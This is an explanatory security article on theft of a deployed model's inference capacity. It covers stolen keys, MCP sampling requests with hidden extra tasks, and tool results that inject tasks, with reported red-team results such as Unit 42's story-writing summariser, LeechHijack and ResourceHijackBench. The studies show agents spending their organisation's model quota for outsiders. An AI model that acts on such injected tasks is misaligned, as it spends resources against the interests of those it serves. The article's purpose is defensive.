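# Unauthorised use of a deployed model's inference capacity through compromised tools and clients

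## What inference capacity is and who is allowed to spend it

Inference means running a language model to produce output, and inference capacity is how much output an account can obtain. The account's quota, budget or hardware sets that amount. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell capacity by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes.

An organisation that buys capacity usually gives its people access to the model through a client, which is a program authorised to call the model, such as a coding assistant or a chat application. The client connects the model to tools, which are programs that the model or the client can call for data or actions. Many clients now run the model as an agent that plans, calls tools and reads their results in a loop until a task is done. An attacker who controls one of these programs, or who copies a client's credential, can make the model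 work for someone else at the organisation's expense.

Security researchers name the attack according to how the attacker gains access. LLMjacking is the use of someone else's paid model access through stolen credentials or exposed endpoints (network addresses where a model accepts requests from anyone). In resource hijacking, the attacker gets an agent to use resources on the attacker's behalf without ever obtaining the credentials.

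### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks a coding assistant why a test fails. The employee writes the question and holds, at most, a login to the assistant. The client builds the prompt by adding its developer's standing instructions and a description of every tool the model may call. It then attaches the organisation's credential and sends everything to the provider. In some organisations, a central proxy that carries all model calls attaches the credential instead. The organisation pays for every token, including those that nobody in the organisation wrote. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4,100 tokens of standing instructions and 8,700 tokens of tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

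The model cannot run the test itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, which the client's own code usually carries out. The client then sends a new request with the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. The organisation pays for the model's reply as output and for the result as input. The tool needs no credential for the model, though it may hold one for a database or another service. But the model reads text from the tool's author twice, first in the tool's description and then in its result. The loop repeats until the model asks for no more tools, and the client then shows the employee the answer.

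Throughout the loop, the client holds the credential and the organisation pays, but who writes the prompt changes at almost every step.

Many clients reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools. The Model Context Protocol specification calls the whole application the host and uses "client" only for a connector inside it that talks to exactly one server. The full conversation stays with the host, which also coordinates access to the model. A feature called MCP sampling lets a server send the client a prompt to run on the client's model. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 specification deprecates sampling but does not yet remove it.

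### What a token costs, and why an agent pays for it many times

A token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of its two newest models, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger one, costs $8 and $40. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices as Astra's for the company's strongest generally available model.

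*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that output costs more than input because the model generates it one token at a time. Cached input costs least because the provider can reuse the stored result of processing it earlier. On GPT-6.2 Sol, cached tokens cost 10 cents per million. Storing text in the cache for 30 minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input. The price of a call is therefore the total for any cached tokens, newly stored tokens, other new input and output, each charged at its own rate.

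The model keeps no memory of the previous call, so the client sends the entire context again with each call, and the organisation pays again for all of it. For example, an agent on GPT-6.2 Sol might begin with 13,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. If it writes 200 tokens and receives 1,600 tokens of tool output at each call, its context grows by 1,800 tokens a call. If the cache never fails, the costs are as follows.

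| Model calls | Re-reading old context | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.08 | $0.14 | $0.05 | $0.27 |
| 50 | $0.28 | $0.25 | $0.10 | $0.63 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $0.48 | $0.20 | $1.68 |

Going from 50 calls to 100 multiplies the bill by 2.7. New input and output grow in proportion to the number of calls, but re-reading earlier context grows roughly with the square of that number, because there are more calls and each carries a longer context. By the hundredth call, the bill includes about 10 million re-read tokens, although the context holds only 191,000. Without caching, the same run would cost more than $20.

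The sizes in this example are close to real ones. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their own work. Re-reading made up 59.5% of the cost and output 11.2%. The median session cost 61 cents and the average one $9.70, while one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. Because honest use varies this much, theft is hard to detect by its size alone.

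A thief who works through an agent costs the organisation more than the price of the output the thief gets. In the median step that Zhu and colleagues measured, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, such a step costs about 1.6 cents, of which 0.2 cents is for the output. When a tool adds text to the context, the organisation pays for that text again at every later call until the client trims the context or the session ends.

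### Quotas and credentials

A thief can spend up to an account's limits, even if its owner normally spends less. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes two kinds of limit. A spend cap limits the bill for a calendar month to $500, $1,000 or $200,000 in the three standard tiers; customers on custom terms have no cap. Rate limits restrict requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. In the top standard tier, an organisation can use 10 million uncached input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute with Claude Opus 5.5. At list prices of $4 and $20 per million, a thief who could use the full allowance would spend $80 a minute and reach the monthly cap in under two days. Cached reads cost money but do not count towards the input limit, so spending can be even faster.

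An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware is not billed per token. Someone who uses the model without authorisation takes up machine time and makes the organisation's own users wait.

Three kinds of credential give access to an account. An API key is a fixed secret string, and anyone who has it can make calls until someone revokes it. A cloud identity is an account in a cloud provider's access system, with permissions attached. AWS, Amazon's cloud, issues short-term keys for its model service that last at most 12 hours and carry the permissions of the identity that created them. It also issues long-term keys, which it recommends only for exploration. A session token, or access token, is a temporary credential that represents a login or a running program, and is unrelated to the tokens of text a model processes. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a scheme in which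 a program proves its identity through the organisation's own identity provider and receives an access token that expires in minutes. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes an equivalent scheme.

Short-lived credentials make a stolen copy less useful. They can also give each program its own identity and audit trail in place of a shared key, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*. They protect much less against a compromised tool, because the client legitimately fetches a new access token and uses it to run the model on whatever input the tool supplies.

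### Four questions that define unauthorised use

A definition based only on credentials would therefore miss much of the subject. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission to act is not enough, and that the source of the task, the owner of the resource, the allowed purpose and the actual beneficiary must also be consistent with one another. Adapted to inference capacity, this test becomes four questions: whether the credential was validly held, whether the caller was allowed to use it, whether the purpose was allowed, and who benefited.

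A use is unauthorised if the answer to any of the first three questions is no. The fourth question helps identify what kind of event took place, but its answer alone is not enough to determine whether the use was authorised, because some deployments, such as public support chatbots, are designed to benefit strangers.

| Case | Credential validly held? | Caller allowed? | Purpose allowed? | Who benefited? |
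|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | No | No | No | The thief or the thief's customers |
| Summarising tool that adds work of its own | Yes | Yes | No | The tool's operator |
| Employee's private project | Yes | Yes | Depends on policy | The employee |
| Badly written tool that loops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |

The summarising tool is a harder case than the stolen key because the organisation installed the tool and the client made each call with its own credential. Every identity check passes, even though the calls serve the wrong purpose. Zeng and colleagues tested how readily agents go along with this kind of misuse, using 900 attack prompts in simulated workplaces. Across four models, attempts to have the agent use a resource for the attacker succeeded 62 to 84 percentage points more often than attempts to obtain the resource directly. In the category that includes model quotas and budgets,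 the agent used the resource for the attacker in 79% to 94% of attempts. Each test case contained a request to the agent, so the results are better evidence of agents' willingness to use resources for strangers than of the risk from compromised tools in particular. They still suggest that protecting the key alone is not enough.

An organisation can judge whether a use fits a tool's purpose only if it has written down what the tool is for. A second pass to check its own summary is arguably part of a summariser's job, but translating a stranger's documents is not. Private use by an employee also has to be judged against a policy, since some employers tolerate it and some forbid it. Without a policy, it is unclear whether the use fits the tool's purpose. Even if it doesn't, the organisation knows whom to talk to, so this is a matter more for a manager than for an incident team.

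The looping tool passes all three tests. Its calls served a task that someone had legitimately set, so the result is waste, not unauthorised use. The bill may still look just like one from an attack. If the tool's author had written the loop on purpose, the tool would fail the purpose test and the use would be unauthorised, but the usage record would be the same. An investigator who finds a loop therefore has to examine the tool before calling the loop an accident.

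### Neighbouring crimes

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the model elsewhere indefinitely. Capacity theft yields no copy and ends when the thief loses access. It also differs from data theft, where the thief wants the organisation's information, because a capacity thief may have no interest in that information. A compromised tool can do both, but the defences differ. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, groups data exfiltration with resource abuse but prescribes two remedies for the group, monitoring data flows and enforcing quotas.

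Cost harvesting, also called denial of wallet, is the attack most similar to unauthorised use of inference capacity. The attacker drives up the victim's model bill to cause financial damage and does not need the output. Business Standard reported that the security company CrowdStrike found it to be the most common technique in the "impact" category of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, between July 2025 and June 2026. That category made up 8% of the techniques CrowdStrike observed, and techniques for gaining access to models made up another 16%. These percentages cover only what one company observed and do not measure how many organisations lost money.

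Stealing capacity and deliberately running up a victim's bill both produce large bills, so investigators have to distinguish them by looking at the requests. CrowdStrike described a case from May 2026 in which an attacker with a stolen cloud identity sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling took effect. The requests varied in length and went to several models and regions, and many appeared to come from customers to whom the attacker was passing on access. Someone wanted the answers, so this was capacity theft, regardless of its effect on the victim's bill.

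Cryptojacking, the hijacking of computers to mine cryptocurrency, is an older, related abuse. In both cases the thief takes computing power and leaves the owner with the cost, and each action can look legitimate on its own. But a cryptojacker has to run software on the victim's machines or cloud account, while a thief with a stolen model key doesn't have to install anything. Stolen inference also produces text instead of coins, and the text is worth something only if it reaches the person who wanted it. A thief with a stolen key receives the text in the provider's reply, which the organisation doesn't see. A thief who works through a compromised tool has to get it out through the client or one of its tools, which the organisation can monitor.

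## Checking what a connected tool may ask of the client's model

In MCP sampling, a server writes a prompt, the client sends back the model's answer, and the organisation pays for the call. This gives a malicious server an easy way to collect the output of unauthorised calls. Legitimate servers use sampling for much the same reason, since it gives them access to a model without an API key or bill of their own.

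### How a server gets a model call

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains the feature with a tool that summarises files. Without MCP sampling, the server would have to produce the summary with its own code. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the part of the current specification that defines the feature, describes an exchange that would run as follows for such a tool:

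1. The model chooses the summarising tool, and the client calls the server.
2. The server replies that it needs more input and encloses a request for the model.
3. The client shows the request to the user, who can approve, edit or refuse it.
4. The client sends the approved prompt to the model.
5. The client shows the model's answer to the user, who can again approve or edit it.
6. The client repeats the original tool call with the answer attached, and the server finishes its work.

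If the user refuses, the client can simply drop the call, because the server is not waiting for a reply.

The server's request contains the messages for the model and a maximum number of output tokens. It can also contain a system prompt, which gives the model instructions for that call, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The server can suggest models by name and rate the importance of cost, speed and intelligence from 0 to 1, but the client chooses the model. The server can also request context from every other connected server, through an option that the specification is phasing out. Including that context would expose information and increase the number of input tokens billed. The result returned to the server includes the text, the model's name and, if known, the reason the model stopped.

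Since the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server can also supply tools for the model to use during the exchange. The exchange then becomes an agent loop in which the server runs the tools and writes each new request, so one tool call by the user can lead to many model calls. Fifty requests that each produce 4,000 tokens would cost $2 in output alone on GPT-6.2 Sol and $8 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The specification recommends limiting the number of rounds but gives no figure.

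### What the specification requires of the client

Nearly all the safeguards for MCP sampling are worded with "should" rather than "must". In technical standards, "must" means a requirement, and "should" means a recommendation that a developer can depart from for good reason.

| Safeguard or choice | Status |
|---|---|
| A person can refuse a request | Recommended |
| The user can read and edit the prompt before the model receives it | Recommended |
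| The user can review the answer before the server receives it | Recommended |
| The client limits how often a server can make requests | Recommended |
| Client and server limit the rounds in a tool loop | Recommended |
| The client respects the server's maximum number of output tokens | Required |
| Which model answers | Client decides |
| Whether to use the server's system prompt | Client decides, and need not tell the server |
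| What the review screen looks like | Client decides |

A client that runs every request without showing it to anyone can therefore still meet the specification's requirements.

The token limit is the only binding rule about quantity, and the server sets it. The limit is a maximum, so a client can stop the model earlier, but the specification does not instruct clients to set a limit of their own. The limit covers only output, so a server can attach very long messages and the organisation pays for the input. Legitimate requests can have small limits. The specification's examples allow 100 tokens for naming a capital city and 1,000 for a weather report.

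### The summariser that also wrote a story

Unit 42 tested what a malicious server can do, assuming that the client, the host application and the model are uncompromised. The server may be malicious from installation, or an attacker may take it over later. Unit 42 did not study how an attacker gets someone to install the server, or attacks on flaws in the protocol's software.

The team built a code summariser from one of Anthropic's demonstration servers and connected it to a coding assistant it did not name. When the user requested a summary of a source file, the tool used MCP sampling to get one from the model. The server had added an instruction to the end of its prompt that made the model write a fictional story as well. The server received both, but the user saw only an ordinary summary. The story added about 1,000 words, which were billed to the user.

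A thousand words of output is about 1,300 tokens, which cost 1.3 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.3 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra. An individual user is unlikely to notice that. But if 1,000 developers each used such a tool 20 times a day, the extra output would cost about $270 a day on Sol and $1,070 on Astra.

This client condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so a user could have found the story only by expanding the raw server output. Unit 42 cautions that other clients may show the full response or warn about hidden content. Its test of one client therefore does not show how widely the trick would go unnoticed.

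The provider charges for the model's answer whether or not anyone sees it. Even a client that shows every tool result in full may not reveal the theft, because the server writes that result and can leave out part of the model's answer. An investigator needs the MCP sampling exchange itself, meaning the prompt the client sent to the model and the model's answer.

Unit 42's account does not mention a review screen for the server's request. A client that followed the specification's recommendations would have let the user review the prompt before it went to the model and the answer before it went to the server. The added instruction was short and came after the main request, so it would have been much easier to miss than the 1,000 words of fiction it produced in the answer. Reviewing the answer comes too late to save the tokens, but it can keep the text from the server and alert the user to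 avoid the tool.

In Unit 42's other two demonstrations, the server used MCP sampling to plant instructions that changed the assistant's behaviour for the rest of the conversation, and to make the assistant write a file the user had not requested.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by malicious servers into 12 categories according to the part of the server involved. Abuse of MCP sampling appears in two of them: the internal logic of tools and the internal logic of resources (data items that a server offers for reading). A reviewer who inspects only a server's tools could therefore miss it.

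The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' threat model publishes a server that looks useful and never violates the protocol. This assumption suits MCP sampling, because a request with an extra task added is still valid. The researchers built working examples for all 12 categories and found that existing scanners were insufficient to detect malicious servers. More than 16,000 MCP servers were public by August 2025, most of them from community developers, so an organisation cannot assume that anyone has vetted the one it wants to install.

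### From popular request to deprecation

MCP sampling was part of the protocol's first specification, in November 2024. When Microsoft's code editor VS Code added it in June 2025, *The Complete MCP Experience* (Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt, 2025) called it perhaps the "most upvoted" MCP capability and promoted it as a way for servers to use a developer's existing model subscription. The protocol's maintainers added tool support to it in November 2025 and deprecated it eight months later.

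*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026), the proposal behind that decision, gives mostly practical reasons. Few clients support the feature, and implementing it correctly means handling human approval, model selection, security and tool loops. Van Gent also calls it the most security-sensitive of the proposal's three features, because it creates openings for prompt injection and data theft. The proposal does not mention theft of inference capacity.

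The July 2026 revision also restricted when a server can make a request. Previously, a server could send one to the client without being called first. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the server must now include the request in its response to a call from the client. A server that follows the new revision can therefore start model calls only while a client is calling it. The change would not have stopped Unit 42's summariser, which acted only when the user needed a summary. Model Context Protocol's Python documentation adds that requests in the new form reach the same client code as before. A client that approved requests automatically before an upgrade may therefore continue to do so afterwards.

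Model Context Protocol (2026) allows the feature's removal no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Van Gent notes that even after removal, a client and server that agree on an older version of the protocol can still use the feature.

The maintainers recommend that servers call a model provider directly instead. If the server's operator pays for those calls, the organisation's capacity is no longer exposed in this way. But if the operator asks each customer for an API key, the organisation still pays, and the server now holds a credential it did not need before. The client also can no longer review the requests.

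### Which clients accept these requests

Most clients do not support MCP sampling. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list, shows full or partial support in 17 of about 110 clients, including GitHub Copilot in VS Code, goose, Amp and Postman. It shows no support in ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Claude Code or Anthropic's Claude apps. GitHub has also added sampling to the command-line version of Copilot, and the release notes *npm @github/copilot 1.0.13-0* describe a prompt for users to review and approve requests.

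An organisation can test which features a client declares by connecting it to a small probe server that records them. In an October 2026 test of this kind in modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients*, Claude Code did not declare MCP sampling. The test is also useful for clients that an organisation has built itself. A program that uses MCP's official Python toolkit declares sampling only if its developer has supplied code to handle sampling requests.

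VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* describes approval for each server, whereas the specification recommends letting users review each request. Copilot handles an approved server's requests only while it is working on something for the user. In Autopilot mode, where the agent works with little supervision, the user must have approved the server beforehand.

VS Code's older Local harness, a component that runs the agent's loop, has stronger controls. The user can restrict which models a server may use and can open a log of its requests. These controls do not apply to Copilot's newer runtime, and Microsoft will remove the Local harness in February 2027. Organisations that rely on the log will need another record of these requests by then.

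### What to check for each server

The first check is whether the server needs MCP sampling. Under the July 2026 revision, a server must not rely on a feature that the client has not declared, and it returns a specific error if it needs that feature to proceed. An administrator can connect the server to a client without MCP sampling and try each tool and resource. If they all work well enough, the organisation has no reason to allow sampling.

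If something fails, the client's model may still do the job in the main conversation. For example, a file summariser could return the file's text for the model to summarise where the user can see the result. The case for MCP sampling is that it keeps long text out of the main context. GPT-6.2 Sol can read a 10,000-token file once for 2 cents. Keeping the file in the main context adds 0.1 cents to every later call, even when the file is cached. The saving can add up over a long session, but it is a weak reason to let an unfamiliar server write prompts at the organisation's expense.

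Next, the administrator should check what the user sees, most directly by sending a harmless request from a test server and watching the client. Before calling the model, the client should show the whole prompt, including the system prompt and any tools the server has supplied. Before the server receives the model's answer, the client should show the answer itself, not just a condensed version of the tool's final result. The administrator should also note whether one approval covers a single request or all future requests from that server, and whether the client logs both prompts and answers.

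The token limit needs a separate check because the server proposes it. A three-point summary needs a few hundred tokens, so a request for 4,000 needs an explanation. Unit 42 recommends that clients set token limits by type of operation and cap how often a server can make requests. If the client does neither, the organisation has to rely on budgets set elsewhere.

These checks apply only to the server version that the administrator tested. Zhao and colleagues describe launch settings that fetch the newest version of a server every time it starts, so the code may change after approval. Organisations should pin the server to the tested version and repeat the checks before each update.

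Administrators can also decide centrally which servers may connect. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes such rules for the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line client and VS Code. If a policy is malformed or the client cannot verify it, the client blocks the connection. GitHub warns against treating a server's label as a security control, because users can rename servers. An approved server can still misuse MCP sampling, so an allowlist does not replace the other checks.

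### How much a person can review

Reviewing every request quickly becomes a burden. In one of the specification's examples, a server needs two model calls to report the weather in two cities, and the client asks the user to approve the first request, the model's tool calls, the follow-up request and the final answer. At two approvals per model call, a tool that makes ten calls would require 20 approvals.

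Careful reading also costs more than the tokens it might save. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word prompt takes eight minutes to read. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, those eight minutes cost $8, about 600 times what Unit 42's story would cost on GPT-6.2 Sol. Most people would soon start approving requests without reading them. Shen and colleagues list this problem, known as consent fatigue, in their catalogue of MCP threats. For the group of threats it belongs to, they prescribe software-enforced policies and runtime safeguards.

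Approving each server takes the user much less effort, but the user decides before seeing any of the prompts. The decision therefore rests mainly on trust in the publisher, and it offers little protection if an attacker later takes over a legitimate server, one of the two cases in Unit 42's threat model.

It is better to approve servers centrally and have the client enforce token and request limits automatically, so that users see only the requests that exceed them. Someone should also read a sample of the logged exchanges, perhaps guided by statistical flags, because a reader would easily notice a story attached to a code summary, while the token count may barely change. Reviewing every request still makes sense when requests are rare or the prompts contain confidential material, since a leak could do far more harm than the loss of tokens.

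If a client has neither its own limits nor a usable log, the organisation should refuse MCP sampling on it. Few servers are likely to depend on sampling, because most clients lack it. Refusal prevents the server from sending its own prompts directly to the model, although a tool can still inject work through its ordinary results.

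## Recognising tool output that sets an agent to work for someone else

Even if an organisation refuses MCP sampling, its tools still return results, and a result can contain a task. The model reads the task as part of the current conversation, and the organisation pays for any work the model does on it.

### Why the agent does the work

Agents are useful because they act on what their tools return. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent uses the result of each action to adjust what it does next. If a test fails because a file is missing, a coding agent should look for the file, even though the user never mentioned it. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents therefore treat a tool's result as trusted feedback from their environment, even when the text comes from a stranger who published the tool.

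In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. In the best-known cases, the attacker wants the agent to leak files or run dangerous commands, which the model may refuse to do and the permission system may block. A request to answer a chemistry question is likely to get past both the model and the permission system. Neither returning text from the tool nor answering the question requires extra permission.

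If an organisation told its agents to ignore every instruction in a tool result, many legitimate tools would stop working properly, because their results include instructions to fetch the next page, correct a date format or log in again. Someone or something therefore has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request, as these do, or an unrelated one, such as a stranger's chemistry question.

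### A working tool that also collects answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, built tools that steal model output in this way. Each tool does its advertised job but also contains dormant code that, once active, fetches a task from the attacker's server and returns it in place of the result the agent requested. The agent works out an answer. Because it still lacks the result it needed for the user, it usually calls the tool again and includes the answer in the call. The tool sends the answer to the attacker and returns the genuine result, which it had kept from the first call.

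For a tool that formats text, the client's record would look roughly like this:

| Step | Normal run | Run with stolen work |
|---|---|---|
| First call to the tool | Text to format | Text to format |
| Tool's result | Formatted text | A task on another subject |
| Model's next output | Reply to the user | An answer to that task |
| Second call to the tool | None | The same answer, sent as input |
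| Tool's second result | None | Formatted text from the first call |

The whole theft takes place in the main conversation, so, unlike theft through MCP sampling, it leaves both the task and the answer in the client's ordinary transcript, as long as the client keeps tool inputs and results in full.

The second call is probably the best place to look because a tool's input should suit its function, while its result can contain almost anything, especially if the tool searches the web. For example, a formatter should not need the answer to a law exam question.

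The tool also has to contact the attacker twice, once to fetch the task and once to deliver the answer. If the tool runs on the organisation's machine, an administrator can see those connections. A calculator that contacts an outside server, for example, needs an explanation. Many local tools can make such connections because they inherit the agent's network access. If the tool runs on its publisher's server, the organisation can see only what it sends to the tool and what the tool returns.

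Testing a tool before installation may reveal nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could leave a tool harmless until many people depend on it and then switch on the theft remotely, perhaps only for regular users who have finished their security tests. Pinning the version doesn't help if that version already contains the dormant code, since the tasks come from outside the code. The publisher of a hosted tool can also change its code without the organisation installing anything.

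### What the LeechHijack tests measured

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results provide little direct evidence about the models that organisations now deploy. The tests covered deployments where the agent and its tools ran locally, where a local agent used remote tools, and where everything ran in the cloud. They compared models using only one agent program, OpenManus, and compared agent programs using only DeepSeek.

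The users' tasks came from two public benchmarks. GAIA contains problems that require web searches and several steps, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. For the stolen work, the researchers used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The malicious tools belonged to the categories of research and data, browser automation, file systems and developer tools, which account for 91.5% of the tools on the MCP platform the researchers surveyed.

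An injected task generally took more than 6,000 tokens, with a range of about 3,600 to 20,800 depending on the model, the agent program and the type of tool. On average it cost 18.62% as much as a benign request. Most of the tokens were existing context that the model had to read again, and the answer was a small part.

Total token use was a poor guide to whether a theft had occurred. In six of 28 comparisons across the four models, runs with the attack used fewer tokens than runs without it, because the interruption changed how the agent approached the user's task. With Qwen and file-system tools on GAIA, the average fell from about 50,500 tokens to 37,600. With Gemini and browser tools on GPQA, it rose from about 71,100 to 130,200.

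Users would hardly notice the delay. The attack added 3.33% to the running time on average, or about three seconds per injection. A normal DeepSeek run with research tools on GAIA took 119 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 122 seconds.

The users' own tasks were mostly unaffected. In the same 28 comparisons, accuracy fell in 13, rose in 14 and stayed the same in one, which looks like chance. The paper's text reports an 8% fall for Gemini, but its table shows Gemini's accuracy rising in six of seven comparisons. The agent program Pydantic-AI did much worse. With DeepSeek as its model, accuracy fell in six of seven comparisons, by between 7 and 25 percentage points. An organisation that runs such an agent might notice worse work before a higher bill. But these agents often failed even without an attack, so a single wrong answer would not reveal that a tool was compromised.

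Zhang and colleagues give an average success rate of 77.25%. This is the mean of six results for DeepSeek alone, from three of the four agent set-ups. The comparison of all four models on GAIA gives a wider range, from 43.62% to 75.61%:

| Model | Published MMLU score | Stolen MMLU questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.70% | 75.61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.10% | 67.91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.38% | 65.00% |
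| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.40% | 43.62% |

These percentages count only correct answers. An agent that worked on the question and got it wrong still spent the organisation's tokens, so the share of injections that used the victim's tokens is probably higher. The percentages also overstate how much useful work the thief got, because guessing alone would get a quarter of four-option questions right. The published scores come from the models' developers, who may have used different prompts and settings, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with the hijacking.

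### When the thief is the person asking

The best evidence on newer models comes from ResourceHijackBench, which Zeng and colleagues used to compare using a resource for an attacker with handing it over. But in this benchmark the attacker is usually the person who gives the agent its task, and the tools are uncompromised.

The benchmark contains 300 scenarios with three prompts each, spread evenly over six kinds of resource. One kind includes model quotas and budgets; others cover computing hardware, credentials and the organisation's private knowledge. Every prompt ran in an isolated copy of a simulated workplace that recorded the agent's actions, so an agent that only told the attacker it had done the work did not count as hijacked. Fixed rules decided the clear cases, and a language model judged the rest.

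| Model | Agent used the resource for the attacker | Agent handed the resource over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.6% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 70.0% | 7.6% |

The gap may exist because a request for an API key looks like an attack, while a request to run some samples through a model looks like ordinary work. To tell whether the second request is authorised, the agent would have to know who was asking and what that person was entitled to.

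Attacks often failed for reasons other than the model's caution. Zeng and colleagues classified the failures and found that about half of those for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen involved a refusal or another response to a safety or authorisation concern, or roughly 5% to 9% of all attempts. For Gemini, which had the lowest attack success rate, such responses made up only 4.8% of failures, or between 1% and 2% of attempts. In most of its other failures, Gemini never used the resource. A more capable version of Gemini might therefore be easier to exploit.

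The attacks' success rate also depended on the program around the model. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 84.1% of the attacks succeeded when the model ran in the agent program OpenClaw and 72.3% when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. For attacks on model quotas and budgets, the figures were 93.9% and 79.6%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried the attack on two live platforms, using agents they had deployed themselves. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an outsider asked an agent to carry out a model evaluation. The agent sent the outsider's samples through its own paid model access and returned the results without revealing the key. This is a simple form of theft of inference capacity. In a group chat on Lark, a workplace messaging service, an agent fine-tuned a model for an attacker on GPUs the attacker had no right to use. Both cases show that the attack can work outside a simulator, but the researchers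 attacked only their own agents, and two successes are not enough to estimate how often it would work.

These results matter most to organisations whose agents accept messages from outsiders or from large shared chats. They are weaker evidence about malicious tools, because a model may give a user's message more weight than text in a tool result. A check on the user's opening request, such as the ResGate defence that Zeng and colleagues propose, would miss a task that arrived later from a tool.

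Li and colleagues tested instructions in tool results, though not for stealing model output. They tuned malicious tools against one model, GLM-4.6, to leak data, tamper with files or derail the agent's reasoning, and succeeded in 74.4% of attempts. On four other models, without further tuning, the average success rate was 24.5%. An attacker who publishes a tool for anyone to install usually can't know which model will receive its results, so the lower figure may be closer to what most victims face. But it may understate the risk of stolen output, because a model has more reason to refuse a request to leak data than a harmless exam question. Zhang and colleagues' tools drew correct answers from all four models tested.

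### Tools that only waste tokens

An attacker can also use a tool to run up a bill without collecting anything. Several studies from 2026 measure this kind of cost harvesting and report far larger increases than LeechHijack's 18.62%.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered MCP servers so that an agent had to make several calls with long, useless input before it received the real result. The agent usually still solved the user's task. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, completed 96.2% of one set of tasks under attack and 98.1% without the attack. Across six models, the average query produced about 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens.

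The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, from 87 tokens to 57,255. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, that output would cost 57 cents instead of a tenth of a cent. The multiplier is so high partly because the researchers, who used a simulator, chose tiny tasks that needed one tool and one message from the user. The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded cost $9.70 on average, so an extra 57 cents would add only about 6%.

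The attack would also slow other work at organisations that run their own models. When Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary workload on the same machines during the attack, the workload ran at about half its normal speed.

Simple tools can greatly increase an agent's token use. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 that prompted an agent to repeat checks, return to earlier stages or take on side questions. Each step looked reasonable, but together they formed a loop. In Qwen-Code, a coding agent, the tools increased token use by a factor of 5.5 to 142.4, depending on the model. In the worst case, MiniMax-M2's token use rose from about 46,000 to 6.5 million, and its running time rose from 82 seconds to 38 minutes.

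Whether the user notices depends on the task. On GPQA's science questions, most models in a general-purpose agent kept their accuracy while using 2.5 to 11 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, three models fell below 10% accuracy because the loops used up their budgets or led them to spoil correct solutions. Some runs in Qwen-Code ended with no output.

The coding test was severe, with malicious tools making up 14 of the 58 available, and its multipliers come from only seven problems. An organisation with a single malicious tool might see a much smaller effect. In the general-purpose agent, however, adding 100 legitimate tools to the 14 malicious ones usually left inference use as high or raised it, possibly because the legitimate calls broke up the pattern of malicious ones and delayed the end of the run.

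A tool can keep an agent busy even when its output is accurate. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) examines a customer of an online software service who both writes the agent's request and supplies one of its tools. The request makes the agent wait for a background process to finish, and the tool accurately reports whether it has. In one test, the agent completed its real job and then kept checking until it reached the limit of 200 tool calls, where a normal run needed five. Neither the tool nor the request had this effect alone. Across selected tasks and several recent models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the number of API requests rose by as much as 93.88 times, and every run passed the checks on the original task.

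Read one at a time, those tool results contain nothing false and no instruction to call again. The waste is visible only across the whole run, when further calls stop bringing the user's request closer to completion. In LeechHijack, by contrast, a single result or input can be enough to reveal the theft.

| What to compare | Stolen work | Wasted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the extra output | Has nothing to do with the user's request | Often looks like more work on the request |
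| Pattern of calls | One detour, then back to the task | Repeated calls with little progress |
| What the tool receives | A finished answer that someone can use | Filler or another status check |
| Effect on the bill | Often within normal variation | Often several times a normal run |

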